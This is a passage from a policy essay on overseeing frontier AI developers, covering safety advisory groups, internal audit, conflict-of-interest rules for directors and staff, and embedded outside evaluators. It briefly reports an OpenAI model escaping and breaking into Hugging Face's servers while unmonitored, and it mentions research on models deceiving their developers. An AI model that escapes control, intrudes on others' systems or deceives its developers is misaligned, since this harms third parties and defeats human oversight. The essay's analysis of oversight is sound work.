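| Term | Membership rotates yearly | One year, renewable by the chief executive or delegate |
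| Protection from removal | None stated | None stated |
| Money | No separate fund | Chief executive or delegate provides resources |
| Route to the board | The group decides which cases to send up | Recommendations go to leadership; a board committee can demand reports |

The revision is a step backwards on appointments because it drops even the consultation. It also states that leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". This rule sensibly stops a committee from blocking a release forever by never finishing its review, but it also lets a chief executive skip the review altogether. A deadline for the review would have prevented endless delay without letting the chief executive skip it.

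The revision did improve transparency inside the company. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. This makes it harder to hide a warning. The board can still reverse a decision, but only if it learns of it.

The group also reviews changes to the framework, but leadership again has the final say. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI must halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" capability level until it has specified good enough safeguards. Leadership's control over changes became important in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the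 Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release.

The new rules may well be better. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable, and it slowed its training while it worked on safeguards. Still, management is revising its own limit just when complying with it has become expensive, with advice from a group that management appoints. That group remains advisory under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European requirements. Its recommendations only inform the company's written justification for accepting a risk.

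### OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation

The staff who test the models have also moved closer organizationally to the staff who build them. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

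Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams are now each responsible for a different kind of risk. Who these people report to matters more than whether the change counts as disbanding the team. If the head of safety reports to an executive who also has to deliver new models, that executive hears every warning before the board does and has a reason to play it down.

The merger could have advantages, because safety staff who work alongside researchers find out about problems sooner, and researchers are more likely to listen to colleagues than to a distant committee. But those advantages come from working side by side, which safety staff can still do if the board decides their pay and promotion.

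The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a gap in Caputo's plan. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires a new kind of monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning. Constantin estimates that this takes roughly 20% more computing power. Caputo's separate fund is meant to protect people's jobs and would be far too small to pay for this. A safety team that can't be dismissed but has to beg for computing power isn't very independent, so a board that adopts Caputo's plan should reserve computing power for the team as well as salaries.

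### Internal audit

Schuett would leave the safety teams under management and add an internal audit team to check them. Internal audit evaluates whether a company's risk management works. It is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through the board's audit committee.

The idea comes from a standard scheme called the Three Lines Model. The people who make the product are responsible for its risks. Specialists, such as a security or compliance team, help them and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and tell the board whether the whole system works. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that the risk of a cyberattack is low, and the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that estimate.

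Schuett takes the idea of an internal audit function from corporate practice, especially in finance, so it is an indirect borrowing from the public sector. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes such functions as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public-sector institutions.

At a frontier developer, Schuett's auditors would look for dangerous capabilities that nobody is testing for. They would try to predict later test results from earlier ones to learn how informative the tests are. They would sit in on meetings where staff interpret worrying results, since researchers who want to release a model may explain those results away. They would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Because a pause is so expensive, everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors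 can check that conclusion against the documents and interview the people who reached it. Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to the auditors in confidence.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 specialists in AI companies, universities and civil society, and 86% of the 51 who replied agreed that developers should have an internal audit team. This is weaker support than it sounds, because respondents on average agreed with all 50 proposed practices in the survey and didn't have to choose between them or say what they would give up to pay for them.

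The evidence from other industries is better. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These are mostly correlations, and well-run companies are probably more likely to pay for good auditors. Financial auditors also have accounts to check and settled standards for checking them. Schuett acknowledges that no audit methods exist yet for frontier AI, and that few people know both AI and auditing.

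### How both compare with an inspector general

Unlike an inspector general, whose findings also reach Congress, internal auditors and Caputo's protected safety teams report only to the board. If the board is weak or agrees with management, nobody else hears about the problem.

Inspectors general, internal auditors and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are more alike in their access to documents. Internal auditors are supposed to see everything, as inspectors general do, but their access depends on the company's own rules, and a manager who delays it breaks no law. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works mainly from reports that other staff prepare, but it can ask for more evidence.

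Inspectors general regularly report on unfinished recommendations. A company could easily do the same by publishing twice a year how many serious audit recommendations are still open and how old they are, without describing any of them.

The achievements of inspectors general are hard to measure. Their own council reported about $93 billion in potential savings for the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly $26 for every dollar the offices cost. But much of this is money that agencies would save only if they followed the recommendations, and the offices that calculate the savings have an incentive to overstate them. A safety auditor couldn't produce even this kind of figure, because its successes would be accidents that didn't happen.

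The most convincing evidence on government auditing comes from Brazil, where the central government chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used the lottery to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those that had not. It found that past audits reduced later corruption by about 8%, and it attributed most of this modest effect to fear of legal consequences, which depended on prosecutors and courts. A developer's auditors have no prosecutor to act on their findings, so the board has to impose consequences, for example by delaying a release or cutting an executive's bonus.

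Governments can weaken inspectors general by leaving the job empty. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2018 that 53 of 64 inspector general posts had been vacant at least once in a ten-year period, one of them for a total of six years. An acting inspector general who hopes to get the job permanently has a reason to avoid displeasing whoever makes the appointment.

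Dismissal can also undermine an overseer's independence. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general at once, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A federal judge ruled that September that the removals were unlawful, but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give notice and remove them again. A duty to explain a dismissal protects an overseer only if the people who receive the explanation are willing to act on it. A company can offer stronger protection by requiring directors who don't work for it to approve any dismissal of the head of audit or safety.

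### Which developers have such teams

When Schuett wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, though some may have had them without saying so. The developers had other bodies that did part of this work. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which was mostly concerned with the company's ethical principles. Anthropic had a team whose job was to demonstrate how the company's alignment methods could fail. That team's mandate was the closest to an auditor's, but it tested technical methods and didn't assess management for the board.

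Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that these decisions then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company proceeds. This gives both bodies a chance to object, but the account they receive comes from the people who made the decision.

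OpenAI has told the OECD that it classifies AI risks within an "enterprise risk framework", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. That partly answers Schuett's complaint that developers lacked any company-wide approach to risk. But a company can classify its risks thoroughly without anyone independent checking the result, so this doesn't amount to internal audit. As large listed companies, Google and Meta presumably have ordinary internal auditors, but auditors with a financial background may never look at a model evaluation.

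European rules may change this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, asks signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, and to give that person enough staff, money, computing power and information. Internal audit is an obvious choice for the role, but a company could also give it to an executive who already has a stake in the assessment.

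### Costs and signs of failure

Independent teams slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks that auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, and that fixing them might have added weeks or months. That delay is a serious disadvantage when developers are racing each other. But rushing can also hurt a company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

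Management can also capture the team, usually without needing to give orders. Executives can befriend auditors, offer them a better job later or complain that audits distract researchers. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every internal audit team and recommends outside auditors as a complement. A captured team may be worse than none, because the board will believe that somebody has checked.

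For most developers, internal audit is probably the better place to start, because it needs only a few people and leaves the safety teams where they are useful. It would be especially easy for OpenAI, whose foundation is entitled to use company staff at no charge and could have them set up an audit team under the Safety and Security Committee. Caputo's protections should then go first to the head of that team and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, since everyone else's warnings pass through them.

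A board can usually tell when its internal safety and audit teams lack independence. The top job stays vacant for months, or a series of acting heads fills it. Executives see draft reports before the board does, and the final versions are milder. The head of audit never meets the directors without the chief executive in the room. Recommendations stay open from one year to the next, or management closes them by promising to act later. It is also suspicious if a team never reports anything unwelcome, especially when the company's models have recently broken into someone else's servers.

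## Writing conflict-of-interest rules for directors and staff

A head of audit whom the chief executive can't dismiss may still own shares in the company's chip supplier, and so may the directors who read the audit reports. A developer therefore also needs rules about what its overseers and decision-makers own, what other posts they hold and where they hope to work next.

### From declaring an interest to giving it up

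The mildest public-sector rule requires officials to declare an interest, which involves some paperwork and some loss of privacy. Declaring it is enough when the interest is small, or when the people who hear about it can check the official's advice for themselves.

A declaration is useless if nobody reads it, so governments add a review by someone who can impose a remedy. The reviewer has to know both what the official owns and what the organisation is about to decide, because a shareholding creates a conflict only for particular decisions. Most interests turn out to be harmless and need nothing beyond the review, which costs the salary of someone competent to judge them.

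Recusal is the usual remedy for an interest that isn't harmless. US law makes it a crime for federal executive-branch employees to take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own finances. The law also counts the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an organisation they help to run, and an employer they are negotiating with for a job. Small holdings are exempt, so an official with up to $15,000 of a listed company's shares can still work on a contract with that company. Recusal works when the conflict comes up rarely and somebody else can make the decision, but the organisation loses the recused person's knowledge each time.

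An official who would have to withdraw from decisions every week because of an asset should sell it instead. Selling can be expensive, because a forced sale may bring a low price and a tax bill. The US government lets officials defer the capital gains tax if they move the money into approved investments. A company can't offer that deferral, and shares in a private start-up may have no buyer, so a developer that wants its directors to divest should tell them before they join.

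Selling shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by a job an official hopes to get next year, so governments also impose cooling-off periods. Former federal officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled themselves. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, or for two years if they held the highest ranks. Some good people won't take the post because of these restrictions.

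Companies already use the milder remedies, such as declaration and recusal. In Delaware, a board can approve a deal in which a director has an interest if the director discloses the relevant facts and the disinterested directors agree. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose deals above $120,000 with their directors, executives and large shareholders. The corporate rules on declaration and recusal resemble public-sector rules because company law and public ethics both draw on the much older law of trusts. The disclosure rule is borrowed indirectly from the public sector and reaches developers through securities regulation. None of these rules requires a director to sell investments or wait before taking another job, so a developer that wants those protections has to add them itself.

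### Does declaring a conflict help?

Declaring a conflict of interest is the cheapest and most popular remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

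The advisers who gained from high guesses inflated their suggestions, and they did so by about $4 more per jar when the experimenters told the guessers about the conflict. The guessers discounted the advice too little, so they guessed less accurately and earned less than guessers who weren't told. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, and also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

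It's debatable how much of this applies to a boardroom. The participants dealt with strangers over small sums, while directors work together for years and can lose their seats. But directors may find it even harder to discount advice from a colleague they like. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) did find a benefit from disclosure, as advisers who could turn down a conflict tended to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. A developer can reasonably hope that declarations will discourage people from acquiring conflicts, but it shouldn't rely on them to fix the advice of someone who already has one.

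### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer wants to rent $4 billion of computing power over three years. One of its directors owns 2% of a data-centre company that is bidding for the contract. The bidder is worth $1.5 billion, so the director's stake is worth $30 million, and winning the contract would raise the stake's value by a fifth, or $6 million. The bid is $200 million higher than a rival's. The director owns 0.01% of the developer, so their share of that extra cost is $20,000.

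The director would therefore gain $6 million from a choice that costs the developer $200 million, but may sincerely believe the expensive bidder is more reliable.

| Rule | What the director must do | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare | Tell the board about the stake before it invites bids | The director can still argue and vote for the bid |
| Review | Give a reviewer enough detail to work out the $6 million and choose a remedy | The reviewer may report to a chief executive who wants the director's support |
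| Recuse | Stay out of the specification, the bids, the discussion and the vote | Colleagues know which result would please the director, and the conflict returns with every late delivery |
| Divest | Sell the stake before the board invites bids | There may be no buyer, or the buyer may be a friend who will sell it back |
| Cool off | Take no job with the bidder for a year after leaving the board | The bidder can promise a job for the second year |

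Directors and staff with a conflict have to recuse themselves before the specification is written. If it requires a site in Texas by March, there may be only one possible winner, and the vote will hardly matter.

Recusal would be enough for a one-off purchase of office furniture. But a frontier developer's board discusses computing power constantly, and a director who has to miss all of those discussions isn't much use. This director should sell the stake or resign.

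### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic applies the strictest financial rule from the start, since its trustees are meant to have no stake in the company. A person familiar with the matter told the business reporter Cory Weinberg that trustees receive no shares but earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A fee is better than shares because it doesn't rise when the company releases a model, but it still gives trustees a reason to want another one-year term.

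Two of the first five trustees left because of other posts. Jason Matheny resigned in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, the think tank he ran. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Both left before the conflict could do any harm, but the trust lost much of its expertise in AI safety.

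However, the rule has a gap, which became visible in 2026. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. In August, he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), moving from overseeing the company to working for its management.

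There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper, and Anthropic gained an experienced public official. Any rule the trust has about such moves allowed this one. But the remaining trustees now know that their seats can lead to an executive job, presumably one that comes with shares, and a trustee who wants such a job has a reason to please the company.

US officials who are negotiating for a job must step aside from matters that affect the prospective employer. A trustee couldn't do that, because everything the trust does affects Anthropic. A trustee should therefore have to resign before job talks begin. They should also have to wait at least a year before joining the company, which would make the job less useful as a reward.

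### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards have conflicting duties, whether or not they own shares. The foundation is supposed to control the company on the public's behalf, but nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the restructuring. The two who don't are Kolter and Christiano.

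Recusal can't resolve the conflict for directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards. If all of them stepped aside whenever the foundation had to judge the company, only two people would be left to decide. Divestiture can't resolve it either, because company directors owe duties to the company even if they own no shares.

The overlap helps because directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, whereas a fully separate board would depend on what management chose to tell it. But the foundation can get the same information by sending observers, as it already does with Christiano.

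The foundation could appoint three or four more directors who serve only the foundation, without replacing its whole board. It could let them alone decide matters where the foundation's interests differ from the company's, most importantly whether to give up the foundation's special stock.

### Executives' outside investments

The best public record of an executive's outside holdings comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026 Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. His stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest, about $1.7 billion, was in Helion Energy, a start-up trying to build the first fusion power plant. Altman owns roughly a third of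 Helion and left its board only in March 2026.

Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made an agreement in 2024. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. It did not cover his request in late 2022 that OpenAI's board explore working with Helion, or his vouching for the deal. It also left out his ordinary work at OpenAI, where Helion's interests could easily come up, since he said that securing energy and computing power takes up "a huge percentage" of his time there.

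In a letter to Altman on 8 May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports of a later and much bigger proposal, in which OpenAI would have invested in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Altman's stake would then have been worth around $10 billion. The reports also described employees who avoided the Slack channel about the deal because they worried that their messages might end up in court. This is a serious problem with a half-hearted recusal, because the staff who should have been looking for flaws in the deal had a reason to keep quiet.

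Altman negotiated the $200 million data deal that OpenAI signed with Reddit in 2024, when he held a large stake in Reddit. He said that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the deal, that other people were in the room, and that the board would approve the final terms. He called this a "standard corporate recusal". It may be acceptable under company law, where the main test is whether informed and disinterested directors approved the deal. It isn't recusal by the standards of US government ethics, because negotiating the terms counts as taking part.

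Some of these holdings matter more than others. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, which closely resembles the worked example. But Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. Declaring the stake and staying out of the deal should be enough. Helion makes up about two-fifths of his fortune and sells energy, which OpenAI needs every year. A government ethics officer would probably tell Altman to sell his Helion stake or give up responsibility for energy at OpenAI. A blind trust wouldn't help, because everybody would know it still held Helion.

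Altman rejects the accusation of self-dealing, Musk lost the case, and OpenAI has never bought power from Helion. Still, the episode shows a gap in rules that only forbid people to own the company's shares. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, but that doesn't prevent a conflict of interest, because someone who owns a third of the seller and none of the buyer loses nothing when the buyer overpays. Anthropic's stated rule for trustees, read literally, has the same gap, since it covers a stake in Anthropic but not in its suppliers or rivals.

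### Suppliers that also lend and invest

A company can have conflicting interests too. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it loans to help pay the rent on that equipment. Zinner reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the loans could reach $42 billion at 9% interest, which Anthropic would add to the debt instead of paying in cash. A debt growing at that rate doubles in about eight years.

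Broadcom's new shares are less than 0.1% of Anthropic, so Broadcom has much more to gain as a seller and lender than as an owner. It would presumably like Anthropic to buy a lot of equipment, whether or not that is wise.

Google's position is stranger because it is both one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and a direct competitor. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. This could affect safety decisions, since Anthropic might lose the funding as well as sales if it delayed a model.

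Rules for individual directors don't address this kind of pressure, because it comes through contracts. A board can require that each large contract with a supplier be approved by directors who have no ties to that supplier, and it can publish the main terms. Anthropic's terms became public because US securities rules require a company that goes public to file its important contracts, but a developer that stays private can keep such terms secret.

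According to the same filing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities. A declaration form that covers only what people own would miss this, so it should also cover what they vote or control.

### Staff who bet on what they know

Ordinary employees rarely choose suppliers, but they know things that outsiders would pay for. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have made it easy to profit from that knowledge. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that the markets have tried to attract people with inside information, on the theory that their bets make the odds more accurate.

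News emerged in early 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a company spokesperson as saying OpenAI forbids employees to use such information for personal gain. OpenAI has not named the person or described the trades.

A case at Google is documented in much more detail, although it concerned search data, not AI models. On 27 May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used internal data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The bets were on which celebrities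 would top Google's yearly search rankings, according to *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), from the law firm Sidley. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, and the headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) summarises the defence.

If the allegations are true, Google's policies and warnings did very little to prevent insider trading. Spagnuolo had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality and ethics policies, and a banner on the internal tool marked its contents as confidential. Google told CBS News that the tool was open to all employees (*Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). Polymarket says it flagged the trader itself.

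A ban on using confidential information is hard to enforce, because the employer has to prove what the person knew and that they relied on it. It would be simpler to forbid staff from betting on their employer's models, products or people at all. Such bets can also corrupt safety work, because a tester who has bet that a model will be released by June has a reason to pass it before then.

For most staff, shares in their own employer are a far bigger financial interest than any bet. A developer couldn't realistically make everyone sell, because it would then struggle to hire. But only a few people approve releases or sign off on safety tests, and a developer could pay them in cash rather than shares, as Anthropic does with its trustees.

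### Moving between developers and government

Conflicts also arise when people move between developers and government. An official who hopes to work for a developer may treat it leniently, and a former official can lobby old colleagues. For example, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the French developer Mistral and a shareholder in it. Cuéllar co-led California's working group on frontier models before joining Anthropic's trust and then its management.

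The fear is regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces policy that goes against the public interest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied it through 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They sorted the answers by the channel through which companies exert influence:

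| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Job moves are not among the six most common answers interviewees gave. Most of them did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about capture leading to weak rules or none than about big companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. Interviews like these are a good guide to what informed people worry about, but not to how often those things happen.

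In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tagged 100 news articles using their own list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most frequent kinds were attempts to shape public debate and to get around existing law. They state that the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which the data can't establish. News articles probably underreport job moves, because a quiet job offer is less newsworthy than a lawsuit.

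A cooling-off rule would therefore not affect most of the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues propose broader remedies, including more technical expertise inside government, non-industry funding for AI research and policy work, stricter transparency and ethics requirements, and better access for civil society. In-house expertise seems the most important, because a government with its own experts can check what companies tell it.

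Evidence from other fields suggests that job moves matter. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients were evidently paying for the connection. A long enough cooling-off period gives such connections time to fade.

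But cooling-off rules can drive away the people a regulator needs. In *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, Law and Long (2011) compared US states with and without such rules. Commissioners in states with the rules were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The comparison can't prove the rules caused these differences, since states that adopt them may differ in other ways.

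The loss of expertise would probably be worse in AI. Few people understand frontier models, and nearly all of them could earn far more at a developer. A two-year ban on working in the industry would make a government job very unattractive, because the field changes every few months. The narrower federal rule is a better template, because it lets former officials take technical jobs at developers as long as they don't lobby their old office too soon or represent the company before the government on matters they handled. A developer could adopt its side of that rule now by keeping newly hired officials away from their former colleagues. Developers are already familiar with cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes in its protocols for outside assessors.

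### Making sure people follow the rules

Governments are much better at writing conflict-of-interest rules than at applying them, and among OECD members the gap didn't narrow between 2022 and 2025. The OECD blames some officials for never filing declarations, and authorities for not checking them or telling officials how to resolve conflicts.

Only 21% of countries had checked at least 60% of the declarations filed in the previous two years. Only 31% gave officials a recommendation within twelve months of detecting a conflict, and the contract in question may well be signed by then. Enforcement is weakest for cooling-off periods. Three-quarters of OECD members have them, but just 14% track where former ministers go and 17% track top civil servants. The United States, for example, has a cooling-off rule but tracks neither group.

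These figures describe governments, but a company could easily repeat the failures. A developer's lawyers might collect forms every January and never compare them with the list of suppliers. The developer would have less excuse, though, because it might have only ten directors and a hundred senior staff to cover, while governments have to process declarations from a great many officials. It could check every form, compare it with each large contract before signing, and look up where people went after they left.

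Penalties are harder for a company to impose than for a government. Even among OECD members, only 39% impose a range of penalties in practice, although 75% provide for them on paper. If a developer's chief executive hides an interest, the board has to act against the person the company most depends on. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, he was reinstated within days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. It would help to write a penalty into the chief executive's contract from the start, such as handing over any profit from an undeclared interest, so that the board doesn't have to choose between dismissal and doing nothing.

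## Choosing, paying and admitting outside evaluators

Even a developer that checks every declaration of interest still relies on its own employees to judge its models. They know the models better than outsiders, but they work for management and most presumably own shares. Developers have therefore begun to let in outside evaluators. This helps only if the evaluators feel free to report bad news, which is hard when the company chose them, pays them and can revoke their access.

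Whoever designs an outside evaluation has to decide who selects the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator can see, who controls publication, and who acts on the findings. Governments made these decisions long ago for banks, nuclear plants and their own departments.

### State auditors, bank supervisors and resident inspectors

The US Government Accountability Office is a typical state auditor. After a congressional commission recommends candidates, the president appoints the office's head for a nonrenewable fifteen-year term, so the head has no reason to seek reappointment. The office publishes most of its reports but can't order a department to do anything.

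Bank supervisors have more power and work in less public view. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, keeps examiners permanently at the largest national banks. The banks pay for them through compulsory fees, but a bank can't pick its examiners or withhold the fee because an examiner is harsh. Most of what the examiners find stays confidential. If a bank ignores the examiners, the agency can order it to make changes.

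Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are the closest match for what AI companies now offer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating US plant, and its rules give them access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator must provide an office, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally move to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too friendly with the people they inspect.

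In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to that of its employees. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). But Anthropic copied only the practice of placing supervisors inside the company. A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, whereas Gyges points out that an evaluator's authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

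### The White House accord

Amodei's commitment covered only Anthropic. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI), according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The companies committed to internal safety controls, an internal team to monitor safety, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

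The accord is voluntary, though its text allows that Congress might later turn the steps into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed with the government's AI task force to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its December promise by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't started work.

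The accord borrows from public-sector rules indirectly, by following the pattern of the financial audit. After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress passed a law in 2002 that requires a committee of independent directors, rather than management, to hire and pay a listed company's auditor. The law also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created a public board to inspect the auditors' work. AI auditors face no such inspection, and nothing stops them from doing other business with the developer.

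### Who selects the evaluator, and who pays

So far each developer has picked its own evaluators, though Anthropic has at least published criteria. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in frontier models and for independence, which rules out holding equity in Anthropic or depending on it financially.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, meets the financial part fairly well. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work there in the autumn, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR relies on outside funders and announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

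Anthropic's other big arrangement is harder to defend. In September it named Accenture, the consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). But Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026), and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Anthropic admits that the money should come from a common pool or from government, but says neither source exists yet. That admission doesn't change Accenture's incentives. Anthropic's share of the investment comes to at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised from all its funders in six months, so evaluators paid by developers may soon do most of the evaluation.

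On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that interprets what happens inside them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four credible.

Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Even if it never sells, Goodfire has a strong reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer at that price. It also works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to monitor and debug training, although it will publish some results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The arrangement doesn't give the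 public an audit, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

Some of the evaluators also have financial ties to people and companies with stakes in developers. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, so OpenAI's closest rival owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. Apollo received early grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that these ties have influenced anyone's findings. But AI safety has few large donors, several of them made money from AI companies, and Anthropic's flotation has probably created more such donors. Evaluators should publish their large donors' names and stakes in developers, just as directors declare their shareholdings.

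Personal ties are harder to declare. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. That may be true of particular staff members, and METR could assign others. But disqualifying the whole organisation on these grounds would leave hardly anyone who understands the models well enough to evaluate them.

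METR's record is also some evidence of its independence. In May 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR 2026). One of its objections was that the report relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. An evaluator afraid of losing access would probably have been less critical.

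### What evaluators can see

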